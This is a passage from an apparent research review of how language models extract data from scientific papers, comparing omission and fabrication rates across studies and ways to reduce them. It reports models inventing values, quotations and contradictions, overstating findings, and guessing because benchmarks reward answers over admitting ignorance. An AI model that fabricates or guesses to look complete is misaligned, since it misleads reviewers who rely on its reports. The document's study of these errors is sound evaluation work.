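The authors edited 65.5% of the extracted hypotheses. The edits averaged 43 characters, or 15% of the statement, but even a short edit can reverse the meaning, for example by adding "not". AI papers rarely state a hypothesis outright, so the model often had to construct one from the research questions and findings. It stayed closer to the papers' wording when it reported interpretations, and the authors edited only 24% of those.

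The model did much worse on numerical results. The authors corrected or supplied 1,103 result values, 69.6% of the total. Snelleman and colleagues don't report how many of these were wrong and how many were missing. Many papers presented results in plots, which the model read unreliably. The authors still rated the extracted details of their experiments quite positively, because the output captured the general purpose of each experiment. Those ratings therefore didn't reveal that most of the numbers needed work.

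The selection of papers may have helped the model. The researchers had used three papers to tune the instruction, and two of them were among the 20. Several of the 20 also share authors with the study.

### GPT-4 on materials and COVID-19 papers

Results from GPT-4 were often much worse, though not always because of the model. In *Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction*, Ghosh, Brodnik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rebuild two datasets that scientists had compiled by hand. One covered the strength of metal alloys. With the best instruction, GPT-4 recovered 243 of that dataset's rows (28% recall) and produced 259 rows that matched nothing in it. The other covered the movement of chemical elements through molten rock, and no method recovered more than about 3% of it.

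Two materials scientists examined a sample of the errors and found that 160 of 256 alloy rows that GPT-4 had missed (62.5%) were in figures or in tables that the PDF converter had garbled. The converter could not process figures at all, so the model never received the information in them. These rows are still missing from the reviewer's spreadsheet, but a better model would not have prevented the omissions.

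Many of the apparent hallucinations were not fabricated. About a quarter of the alloy rows with no match in the dataset contained correct compositions and values that the dataset's compilers had not collected. Others contained values from earlier studies that the source paper mentioned. About half were real misreadings, often with a valid alloy but none of its other properties.

*Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction* (2025) covers ten papers that model the spread of COVID-19. In early 2024, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for six items per paper. Three were usually explicit in the text: the location, model type and interventions. For the other three, ChatGPT had to rate how fully the paper dealt with people's travel, perception of risk and compliance with health measures, on a scale from no mention to full analysis.

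The first version of the instructions produced 26 correct answers out of 60. After up to seven versions, the count reached 43, with 28 of 30 correct for the explicit items and 15 of 30 for the judgements. The researchers acknowledge that the final score may be too favourable because they tuned the instructions on the same ten papers.

In eight of its 15 wrong judgements, ChatGPT reported that a paper discussed behaviour when the human coders had found no mention of it. It made the opposite mistake only three times, so these errors don't fit the usual pattern of omission. The other four errors were about how thoroughly the paper discussed behaviour.

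### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Later models generally do better than this, but the studies use different papers and fields, so their rates don't form a trend. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 43 psychology papers with 18 variables each. Claude 4.6 Opus answered 91.3% correctly, GPT-5.2 88.7% and GPT-5 mini 79.6%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the cheaper models, reached 90.6%.

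Simsa and colleagues told the models to answer "check" when they were unsure. Opus did so in 1.4% of its answers and GPT-5 mini in 11%. At most four of the 774 answers expected from each model were missing entirely, and the researchers left these out of the grading. They graded a list with a missing item as false, so the 7.3% of Opus's answers that were false include omissions as well as wrong values. They also rechecked 65 cells that most models had apparently got wrong, and corrected the human reference in about 31% of them.

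In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). The article reports that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in its results table add up to 339 (88.3%).

In the researchers' table, GPT-5.2 has 31 partially correct and 25 incorrect answers, and Gemini 3 Pro has 37 and 21. Between a third and a half of each model's imperfect answers were therefore incorrect, not just incomplete. Some of the incorrect answers distorted the source by assigning a surgical technique to the first operation instead of the repeat. The researchers nevertheless attribute the vast majority of the problems to partially correct answers, mainly ones missing minor details, such as the range that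 belongs with an average.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts*, the study of papers on breast cancer and a suspected virus, has the clearest result on fabrication. The two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no hallucinations or distortions in 75 long answers each. The two smaller ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, had two and seven. But the larger models omitted no less than the smaller ones. In 64 to 68 of its 75 answers, each of the four models left out something that an expert had written.

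That omission count measures the models against the combined answers of three experts, which is a very demanding standard. The experts differed from one another about as much as they differed from the models, so a single expert would probably have fallen short of the combined answer too. Many omissions were minor. The more serious ones concerned methodology, where the models sometimes did not comment on the sample size or name the country of the study.

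GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did make things up in a different task, which was to find contradictions within each paper. GPT-5 invented or misread two contradictions and Gemini 2.5 Pro one. Gemini reported that the numbers for a subgroup did not add up, then showed in the same answer that they did. GPT-5 identified one of the 13 contradictions that a human evaluator had found. It identified 12 when the researchers gave it only the relevant passages.

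*LitCurate* (Shakya, Samuels and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on extracting data for a database of how minerals deep in the Earth compress under pressure. A mineral physicist recorded 220 sets of values from 50 papers, and a second expert audited them. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open model then extracted data from the same papers. Claude Fable 5, which the researchers chose to build the full database, recovered 89.1% of the 220 sets, missing about 24. It also returned about 22 extra sets, equal to 10.0% of the reference total.

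An extra set is not necessarily a fabrication, because papers in this field also quote values from earlier studies and the experts may have overlooked some values. Still, the near-equal counts suggest that a current model can add about one unwanted row for every row it misses.

Shakya and colleagues also measured losses that occur before extraction. They checked the finished database for 50 papers known to contain relevant values, and 13 were absent. The literature search or the ranking of its results had lost ten, and screening had wrongly rejected three. An audit of the extracted records would not reveal these losses, because the missing papers have no records.

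### Which fields fail most often

Models do best on facts that a paper states explicitly and in one place. In Simsa and colleagues' study, the five models together got 100% of the titles and 98.1% of the sample sizes right. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in extracting the author, year, journal and design of the orthopaedic studies.

Models are less accurate when a field needs several items or draws on several parts of a paper. When Simsa and colleagues asked which software packages the researchers had used to estimate their statistical networks, only 72.6% of the answers were right. The rest were false and none was "check", so the models did not flag any of the incomplete or wrong lists. In the orthopaedic study, both models were fully correct in only 44 of 64 fields about the repeat operation. In Simmons and colleagues' study of public-health papers, Llama 3-70B described the objective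 accurately in 19 of 24 papers, but the outcomes in just one.

*SciLitBench* (2026) reports the same decline from fixed bibliographic details to open-ended evidence, and attributes it mainly to models recovering only part of the evidence. In one experiment, Llama 3.3-70B processed 1,000 papers through successive stages of screening and extraction. Of the 33 papers that reached extraction, only four had every evaluated field correct. When each record has many fields, even a moderate error rate per field leaves few records without errors.

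In fields that require a judgement, models tend to make a different error, which is to give a paper too much credit. This happened with the COVID-19 papers and in the cancer study, where the models judged which of ten criteria for a cancer-causing microbe each paper supported. One paper was a review that compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, which is indirect evidence at best. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10. GPT-5's scores were much closer to the experts'.

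*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) shows that models can quote articles accurately but still misjudge how they use a term. The study tested Codex, Claude and NotebookLM on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a flow of warm air from Spain that can bring thunderstorms to countries further north. Codex and Claude quoted the articles word for word every time, and NotebookLM altered 7 of 101 quotations. All three also recognised the 18 articles that discuss the phenomenon in substance. But they were unreliable at judging what an article did with the term, and their mistake was to class passing mentions as substantial discussions.

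### Repeated runs

The same model can omit a finding in one run and report it in the next. When Oami and colleagues repeated their extraction over three sessions, the models' background entries agreed 76% to 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest for outcomes, where the models also made the most errors. It was 65.6% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 56.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and lower still for ChatGPT-4o.

Part of the variation may come from the web interfaces, which did not let the researchers fix the model version or the amount of randomness. Li and colleagues set the randomness to zero and found in preliminary tests that repeated runs differed only in formatting. But when Simmons and colleagues kept randomness close to zero, on average only 7.1 of ten consecutive runs gave the same answer. They counted answers as the same only if the format matched as well as the content.

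GPT-5 was more consistent in the cancer study, with 92.3% stability over 30 runs. That test covered only two papers and eight questions, all answered with a fixed option or a rating. Free text and long tables of results leave more room for variation.

Differences are much larger when a model also has to find the papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested several research agents, running each five times on a request for published calcium-binding measurements. Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, but its runs recovered between 37% and 74% of the reference set. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered between 5% and 37%. These figures measure the search as much as the extraction, and 37% of the real papers that the agents cited were not freely accessible. One run of such an agent is therefore a poor basis for concluding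 that a finding is absent from the literature.

### Why the rates differ

Omissions are not the most common error in every study. In Simmons and colleagues' study, Llama 3-70B left 8 of 173 fields empty (4.6%) and hallucinated 2 (1.2%), but it made major errors in 37 (21%). The definitions explain some of the difference. The researchers counted an entry as missing only if the model returned nothing or a statement that it had found nothing relevant. If it filled the field but left out a small detail, they recorded a minor error, and minor errors made up another 28%. Tan and colleagues found that errors also varied by type of field, with models more often adding too much in method fields but returning too few items when asked for sets of objects and relations.

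A score can also miss distortions if it checks only whether something is present. Sharma's small local model recovered about 70% of the settings an expert had found in physics papers. Sharma calculated that its missed settings outweighed its false detections by a factor of eleven. But a detection counted as correct if the paper gave the setting, even if the model reported the wrong value. When Sharma checked the names of ten software packages, two were wrong.

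Complete failures on some papers can account for much of an omission rate. *ArticleMiner* (2026), a system tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tables from materials papers, had 98.2% precision but only 66.4% recall. The reported analysis covers 111 papers, including 32 for which the system returned nothing. If those 32 contained an average share of the data, recall on the other 79 would be about 93%. A reviewer can deal with 32 empty records much more easily than with a third of the values missing at random, because she can see which papers to reopen.

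The reported rates may depend most on the unit of counting. The table below lists five results, from the coarsest definition of an omission to the finest.

| Study and model | What counted as left out | Share left out | Wrong, extra or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and colleagues, Llama 3-70B | A whole field | 4.6% | 22.5% of fields |
| Shakya and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | A set of values for a mineral | 10.9% | Extra sets equal to 10.0% of the reference |
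| Oami and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o, outcomes | One cell | 29.8% | 6.3% of cells |
| *ArticleMiner*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One table entry | 33.6% | 1.8% of extracted entries |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts*, GPT-5 | Any point made by one of three experts | 89% of answers | 0% of answers |

The omission rate rises steadily down the table, even though Llama 3-70B, in the first row, is one of the weakest models and GPT-5, in the last, is one of the strongest. The papers and tasks also differ between rows, so differences in how omission is defined can't explain the whole increase. But a reviewer who sees a low omission rate should first check whether it would have counted the missing twelve-week result, since a count of empty fields would not.

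## How the errors arise

Most explanations of these errors come from people who looked for patterns in models' mistakes. A few come from experiments in which researchers changed only the input or the instruction. These experiments show that models can overlook material in a long text that they handle well in a short one, that the wording of a question affects whether a model treats missing information as an answer, and that telling a model to be accurate can make it less accurate. The evidence is weaker on why models attach correct values to the wrong variable or report only a few of a paper's many results.

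### Findings scattered over a paper

Suppose the quiz paper gave its two-week scores in the text, its twelve-week scores in a figure and its standard deviation in an appendix. A complete outcome field would need all three, but the software that prepares the paper might drop one before the model receives it. Many of the rows that GPT-4 missed in Ghosh and colleagues' alloy papers were lost this way.

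Li, Sadekar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework*, had a similar problem with papers on how viruses survive and how water treatment removes them. Their system stores each paper as separate passages, tables and figures. In each round of searching, it gives the model the five that best match the requested fields, so a condition stated elsewhere may never reach the model.

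GPT-4o's recall was 61% for papers on ultraviolet disinfection, where a single figure or caption usually supplies most fields. It was 36% for papers on removing viruses by clumping and settling, which spread the conditions over several tables and figures. This scattering probably explains part of the gap, but the second set also has 98 variables to fill, and the researchers identified the causes by examining sample errors by hand. Precision was lower still, at 28% and 24% respectively, so the system also returned many unwanted rows.

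Changing what the model reads gives better evidence. In the breast cancer study, GPT-5 missed nearly all the contradictions when given the full papers but found nearly all of them when given only the relevant passages, so it could evidently recognise a contradiction when the conflicting statements were presented together. However, the shorter input also narrowed where it had to look, and contradictions are harder to search for than a sample size.

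### Right values in the wrong place

A model can find every number in a paper and still connect them wrongly. Tan and D'Souza (2026) examined how well models preserve these connections. Their paper, *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, is separate from the one they wrote with Auer. They collected 52 papers from civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, environmental science and social science, on questions such as which hotel features are associated with high energy use. One expert recorded everything the models were supposed to find, including 1,147 effect sizes.

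The models were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open model. Some requests were for a single fact, such as the country of the study. Others were for a tuple, a group of values that belong together. The longest tuple joined an independent variable (the presumed influence), a dependent variable (the outcome), the statistical method, any special condition and the effect size. Tan and D'Souza scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R and is high only if both are:

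F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The scores below are averages over both models and over two ways of supplying the papers, one at a time or all the papers from a field together.

| What the model had to return | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Study population | 0.35 |
| All variables, whatever their role | 0.44 |
| Independent and dependent variable as a pair | 0.26 |
| The pair with its statistical method | 0.21 |
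| The pair with method, condition and effect size | 0.00 |

Supplying the papers together lowered Qwen3-VL's overall score from 0.35 to 0.18 and GPT-5.2's from 0.28 to 0.24. The papers and questions stayed the same, so this part of the study is an experiment. But with the longer input, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.50 to 0.66 on single facts about a paper's study, such as its country and sample size.

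Tan and D'Souza found that 688 (15.5%) of 4,430 wrong answers to the three requests for variable pairs had the right variables with their roles reversed, as if a hotel's energy use determined its floor area. The papers often made the roles clear in table headers or regression formulas. Tan and D'Souza suggest that the models relied on superficial cues such as which variable came first, but they did not reorder the variables to test this. Some of the swaps may be harmless, because a correlation, unlike a regression coefficient, is the same in either direction.

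In another count, of papers supplied one at a time, 518 of 2,403 wrong tuples (21.6%) attached a real pair of variables to the method, effect size or condition of a different analysis. This happened most in papers that used the same variables in several tables. The quiz record that gives 50% as a two-week score has the same error.

Li, Sadekar and colleagues saw models attach experimental conditions to the wrong virus when a paper discussed two viruses close together. They also give an example of a sentence that could cause this kind of mistake. In it, the experimenters report keeping virus samples in artificial media for three hours and samples in mucus for two. The results are elsewhere in the paper, and a model that applies three hours to all of them gets the mucus data wrong.

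*HUGO-CS* (2026), which presents a dataset on a metal-coating process called cold spray, found that a model might return a requested value under the wrong field name. A checker who compares field names would count this as one omission and one unwanted addition, even though the model had extracted the value correctly.

Tan and D'Souza conclude that models recognise individual items but fail to keep them connected. Wrong connections were common in their counts, but 84.5% of the wrong pairs were not swaps. The models also recognised items poorly, with an F1 of only 0.35 for the study population.

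The falling scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a tuple counts as correct only if every part of it is. If errors in different fields were independent, the score for population together with sample size would be roughly the product of their separate scores, 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for population with country and 0.18 for all three, an average of 0.22. The models averaged 0.24 on these requests. This is only a rough check, because F1 is not a probability, but errors in single fields seem to be enough to explain that decline.

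The study has other limits. Tan and D'Souza used one annotator and considered a second unnecessary because the task was factual, yet deciding which variable is the predictor can take judgement. A second model judged whether differently worded entries meant the same thing, and a whole tuple was marked wrong if one field failed. The models had no tools for running code, so the scores for counts and averages reflect both extraction and arithmetic errors. Tan and D'Souza also give the combined length of the papers from each field as about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 2,000 per paper. That is very short for a full article, so either the figure is a mistake or much of the text was missing.

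### Many results, few reported

The quiz paper has one comparison at two time points. The densest medical paper in Tan and D'Souza's collection has 78 effect sizes, and a model that reports only ten of them may still produce a record that looks complete.

Tan and D'Souza report an average recall on the longest tuple of 0.45 for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. The models recovered nothing from several of the dense papers. These recall figures conflict with the F1 of 0.00 for the same request. With a recall of 0.32, F1 rounds to zero only if precision is below about 0.25%, or one correct tuple in 400. Recovering 32% of the 1,147 effect sizes would give about 370 correct tuples, so the models would have had to return nearly 150,000 in total. They gave only 4,430 wrong answers to all three pair requests combined.

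The two results therefore can't come from the same scoring rule. The recall figures probably count looser matches, perhaps on the variable pair alone, but Tan and D'Souza do not explain the difference. The decline in dense papers may well be real, but neither 0.00 nor 0.32 reliably estimates how often GPT-5.2 gets a complete result right. Near-total failure is not the rule for newer models, since Claude Fable 5 recovered 89% of the value sets in Shakya and colleagues' mineral papers.

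The decline is also only a correlation. Dense papers tend to have larger tables and more analyses of the same variables, and either could cause the losses. To isolate the effect of the number of results, someone would have to add results to a paper without changing the rest.

One possible mechanism is that models tend towards answers of a certain length. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to extract the legal issues from 328,605 court judgments and found that the model had a "preferred" output length. When a judgment needed a longer record, the model's version was too concise and left out some of the issues, so the study split the task into smaller requests. This observation comes from building the system, but it fits the pattern in dense papers.

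A vague request can have the same effect: recall rose in Li, Mathrani and Susnjak's study when they named the outcomes they wanted.

Scores can show that a model left rows out of a list if the scoring distinguishes this error from others. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, missing list rows are the only error that lowers recall without lowering precision, so recall well below precision means that the model left rows out.

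### Fields that invite an answer

Suppose the reviewer adds a field for whether the graders knew which group each student belonged to. The quiz paper does not mention graders, so "not reported" is the only correct answer. "No" would be a fabrication, even though it seems to claim little.

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, had GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it answer 17 questions about each hospital discharge note. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented", and were given three instructions that differed only in wording and layout. Most of the disagreement between the instructions disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models were fairly consistent about whether a finding was present, but much less so about whether the note recorded it as absent or didn't mention it. The larger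 model was no more consistent overall than the smaller one.

One of the three instructions presented every field as a separate question, and it produced clusters of answers that differed from those under the other two. For example, it produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the others produced "not documented". After an automatic procedure rewrote that instruction, the disagreements that the procedure targeted fell from 547 to 75 in a set of 150 notes. Since the notes were the same, the wording must have caused most of the difference. Murin had no human reference standard, so the experiment can't show which answers were right. It also used clinical notes rather than papers, but the same choice between "no" and "not reported" arises when a reviewer asks a model about a paper's graders.

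*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes an invoice-reading system built on the assumption that the form of a request determines the type of error. One request asks GPT-4o for a specific field, and according to Kumar, the model then tends to produce a plausible value even if the field is absent. Another request lets the model list whatever it finds, and Kumar says it then tends to miss fields that don't stand out. Kumar did not measure the two tendencies separately. If the assumption is right, pressing a model to fill every field replaces some omissions with fabrications.

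Grant abstracts provide a clear example of a forced answer. In *NSF-Scify*, Rao, You and colleagues (2025) aimed to collect a large number of claims and research plans from the abstracts of US National Science Foundation awards. One abstract only requested money for junior researchers' registration fees at a cosmology conference, but a small model they had trained for the task still returned a research proposal about advancing the understanding of cosmology.

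A missing field can also cause errors. When Rao and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for claims alone, it often listed planned research as established fact. Asking for plans in a separate field helped keep the two apart. Similarly, if a record of the quiz paper had no field for projected impact, a model could list the suggestion to try the schedule in other courses as an outcome.

### The reward for guessing

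*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guesses, which may explain why a model fills a field when it has found nothing. In its initial training, a model learns patterns in text, but some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date is likely to produce a wrong one. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for that. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

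The argument about scoring is simple. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns none. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and leaving a blank earns zero, so guessing pays however small p is. A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

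p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% sure.

Much of the argument is weaker when the model is given the paper. The part about birthdays concerns facts that a model has to remember, whereas a sample size is stated in the text. A model can still misread what it is given. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate trials it answered two or three, when the correct answer is one. They attribute this to the model's poor fit to the task, since a related model that reasons step by step counts letters reliably.

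The part about scoring still applies if a test gives no credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points whenever the search fails to settle the question. In extraction, though, a blank can be the correct answer. Suppose a model has read the quiz paper and is 90% sure that the paper gives no information about graders. If the model answers that the graders were unaware of the groups, its expected score is at most 0.1 points. Leaving the field empty would earn zero on a test that gives no credit for blanks, but an expected 0.9 on a test like *ExtractBench*, which credits a correct blank.

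To explain fabrication in extraction, we therefore have to assume that models carry over a habit of guessing from their general training. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and a survey of benchmarks, and did not test extraction. A direct test would train two copies of a model, reward only one for correctly leaving fields blank, and compare how often each invents data that a paper is known to lack.

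Existing results only partly support the argument. ChatGPT-4o gave false data more often when a paper lacked the requested information. But GPT-5 fabricated nothing in its long answers about the cancer papers, and Sharma's small model often marked settings as absent when they were in the paper. Most importantly, a habit of guessing can't explain omissions, which are the more common error in most studies.

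### Conclusions without their limits

A model can also distort a finding by making it sound more general than it is. Shortening the quiz paper's conclusion to "Quizzes slow forgetting" leaves out the students studied, the comparison and the twelve-week result.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. It looked for three kinds of broadening: making a claim about a whole category of people or things where the original described particular participants, putting a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective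 and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one when the prompt was a plain request and when it included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
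| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the models, instructing them to be accurate nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), although the effect was reversed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructing them to work step by step made no significant difference. Setting the randomness of the output to its lowest level reduced the odds by 76% compared with a typical setting.

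The experiment shows that the accuracy instruction had this effect, but not why. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation. They tried only one such instruction, so another wording might work better. They suggest that the broadening itself may have arisen because human raters preferred confident, widely applicable answers during training. This resembles the argument about guessing and is also an inference.

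Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of 100 medical articles with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

However, the measure is broad enough to include changes of tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries that went beyond a restricted original equals the number that changed past tense to present, under every instruction tested. The headline rates are therefore close to a count of tense changes. Writing that surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers when the abstract says "was associated" matters less than omitting the 26 weeks from the dulaglutide result. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for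 current ones.

Extraction offers some protection against overgeneralization, because separate fields for population and time point preserve limits that a one-sentence summary might drop. In Li, Mathrani and Susnjak's study of clinical trials, overly general statements made up only about 1% of the errors. The risk is greater in free-text fields such as outcome or key idea, because each entry is still a small summary.

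Rao and colleagues found the same weakness when they examined 802 claims that their small model had extracted from grant abstracts. They judged 2.6% of the claims wrong and sorted the errors into five types.

| Error type | Example from a grant abstract |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The abstract listed the probable research areas; the claim presented them as definite. |
| Mixed information | The claim credited a physics experiment with a successful measurement that an earlier experiment had made. |
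| Overgeneralisation | The abstract mentioned non-dangerous chemicals; the claim called the method potentially harmless to the environment. |
| Omitted information | The claim described a trade-off but left out bandwidth, which changed its meaning. |
| Invented administrative details | The claim named a 2009 economic stimulus law as the source of funding, which the abstract did not mention. |

Overconfidence and overgeneralisation were the most common errors. The invented funding source is probably a stock phrase that the model learned from other abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which extracted the claims used to train the small model, had an error rate of 2.1%. Five of its ten errors were invented administrative details. None of the inventions concerned the science. These rates may be too high, because when Rao and colleagues rechecked 20 of the judgements, more than half of the supposed errors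 turned out to be correct.

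## Prompts, second models and source quotes that reduce errors

Someone who extracts findings with a model can change the prompt, ask for evidence, have the model reread the paper or add a second model. Most of these measures mainly reduce either omissions or fabrications, and some reduce one while increasing the other.

Li and colleagues compared three such measures on the reports of 58 clinical trials. Their baseline was a detailed instruction that was general enough for any medical topic. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points, averaged over three models, and also lists the change in recall for each model.

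| Change to the baseline | Recall | Precision | Recall, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Recall, Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the medical topic | +14.8 | −0.8 | +13.5 | +17.2 | +13.9 |
| Three models' records merged | +5.9 | +2.0 | +14.3 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| Model reviews its own record | +1.8 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.7 |

Only the topic-specific instruction improved recall by a statistically significant margin. The precision figures are less informative because the scoring probably missed many invented statements. The baseline already included requests for a source section and a confidence level for every field, so the comparison can't show whether those requests help.

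### Naming the wanted outcomes

For the trials on bone disease, the topic-specific instruction told the model to act as a specialist and to focus on bone density at three sites and on four markers of bone turnover. This kind of instruction reduces omissions, and recall of statistical results rose by more than 20 points in the meta-analyses with the most specialised vocabulary. The differences were smaller for items such as blinding, which papers usually label clearly.

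The list of outcomes probably mattered more than the specialist role. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) describes a study in which giving a model an expert role made it less accurate at selecting papers for a review.

A list that is too narrow can also cause omissions. If the reviewer of classroom quizzes asks for "the test score two weeks after the lecture", the model can follow the request exactly and still omit the twelve-week result. Asking for "test scores at every time point" would avoid this.

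Naming the outcomes helps less when the fields are vague. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to copy out passages from ten documents on the principles, strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of planning policies that affect health. They tried two sets of instructions. The short version was little more than the review's published protocol and produced 26 relevant passages. The longer one added definitions, worked examples and the name of the policy goal, and produced 47, compared with the 206 that a human reviewer had extracted.

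### Allowing "not stated"

Required fields can lead a model to fabricate values. When a paper didn't report a required number, Sharma's small model sometimes entered a placeholder such as 0.0 or 1.0, which looks like a measurement in a spreadsheet.

The usual remedy is to let the model report that it found nothing. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model to write "Not Reported" unless the source contains an explicit result for the right treatment group and subgroup. If a paper gives a mean of 0.5 but no standard deviation, the entry becomes "0.5 (Not reported)".

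It is harder to say how many fabrications this permission prevents. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports a 5.2% error rate for the extracted data as a whole. Gong and colleagues cite that figure as the rate at which ChatGPT-4o fabricated outcome values instead of reporting them as missing, but it does not show how often the model filled a field that should have stayed blank.

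A stricter instruction is to leave a field blank if unsure, which reduces fabrications but can add omissions. Suppose the quiz paper shows its twelve-week scores only in a figure and gives the standard deviation in an appendix. A model drafts the ten correct statements and the invented one, that the graders did not know the groups. Its confidence is at least 95% for eight of the eleven statements, 85% for the standard deviation, 75% for the statement about graders (many trials work that way) and 70% for the twelve-week scores, which it had to read off the figure.

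| Rule | Statements kept | Precision | Recall | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11 | 10/11 = 91% | 10/10 = 100% | Contains the invented sentence about graders |
| Leave blank below 80% | 9 | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% | Lacks the twelve-week result |
| Leave blank below 90% | 8 | 8/8 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% | Also lacks the standard deviation |

The 80% rule removes a precaution that the paper never reported, but it also removes the twelve-week finding that the benefit did not last. Under the 90% rule, the reviewer can no longer calculate an effect size from the record. No cutoff removes the invented precaution and keeps the twelve-week finding, because the model assigns higher confidence to the precaution.

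The best cutoff depends on how harmful each error is, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring. It is 50% if keeping a false statement is as harmful as losing a true one, and 80% if it is four times as harmful. The harm differs between fields, so a single cutoff for the whole record is crude. The reviewer might be strict about blinding, where a false "yes" makes a weak study look better, and more lenient about outcomes, where she can check a doubtful number against the paper.

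Sharma found a similar trade-off when running the same model with two levels of numerical precision in its working memory. At the higher level, the model reported fewer settings that the papers did not give, and its precision rose from 96.3% to 99.2%, but its recall fell from 78.8% to 73.9%.

Benchmarks can hide this trade-off. *ExtractBench*, the benchmark of business documents, gives a blank and a wrong value the same penalty when the document contains the value. Under that scoring, a guess is better than a blank whenever the guess is more likely to be right than the document is to lack the information. Another 2026 benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, counts the two errors separately, on the grounds that a wrong value puts false information into later work and a blank loses true information. Reviewers need the separate counts to choose between instructions.

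### Asking for a quotation or location

If the model must quote a sentence from the paper to support each finding, a simple text search can catch invented quotations without another model or a human reader. For example, the model might claim that graders in the quiz paper did not know which group each participant was in, although the paper contains no such statement. If the model invents a sentence to support this claim, the search will not find it in the paper.

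Sharma's program ignores capital letters and hyphens, and accepts a quotation if all of it, or at least six consecutive words, appears in the paper. It found 93.3% of the quotations. Another check searched the paper for each extracted number and deleted 51 values that weren't there, which was 16.4% of the values it could test. Some of the deleted values seem to have come from the model's training. For example, the model inserted a well-known measurement of one carbon material into records of papers about other materials.

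The same search can't reveal omissions, because an omitted finding leaves no quotation to look up. Sharma acknowledges that under this check "absent claims are never challenged." Requiring quotations can also cause omissions. When Sharma's program can't find a quotation, it changes the setting to "not reported", so a real finding is lost if the model copies the supporting quotation inaccurately. Findings in figures are presumably at particular risk, because there may be no sentence to quote.

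A real quotation may also not support the value attached to it. Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *TASCopilot*, describe an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments that records whether each quotation appears in the cited passage, appears elsewhere in the paper, matches only approximately or can't be found. They treat whether the quotation supports the value as a separate question, since the model may have assigned a genuine quotation to the wrong field or material. In Sharma's study, for example, a measurement of a silicon compound passed the check as a measurement of pure silicon, and Sharma found the error only by reading the record. In 30 other cases, the model marked a setting as reported even though its own evidence was that the paper had not reported it.

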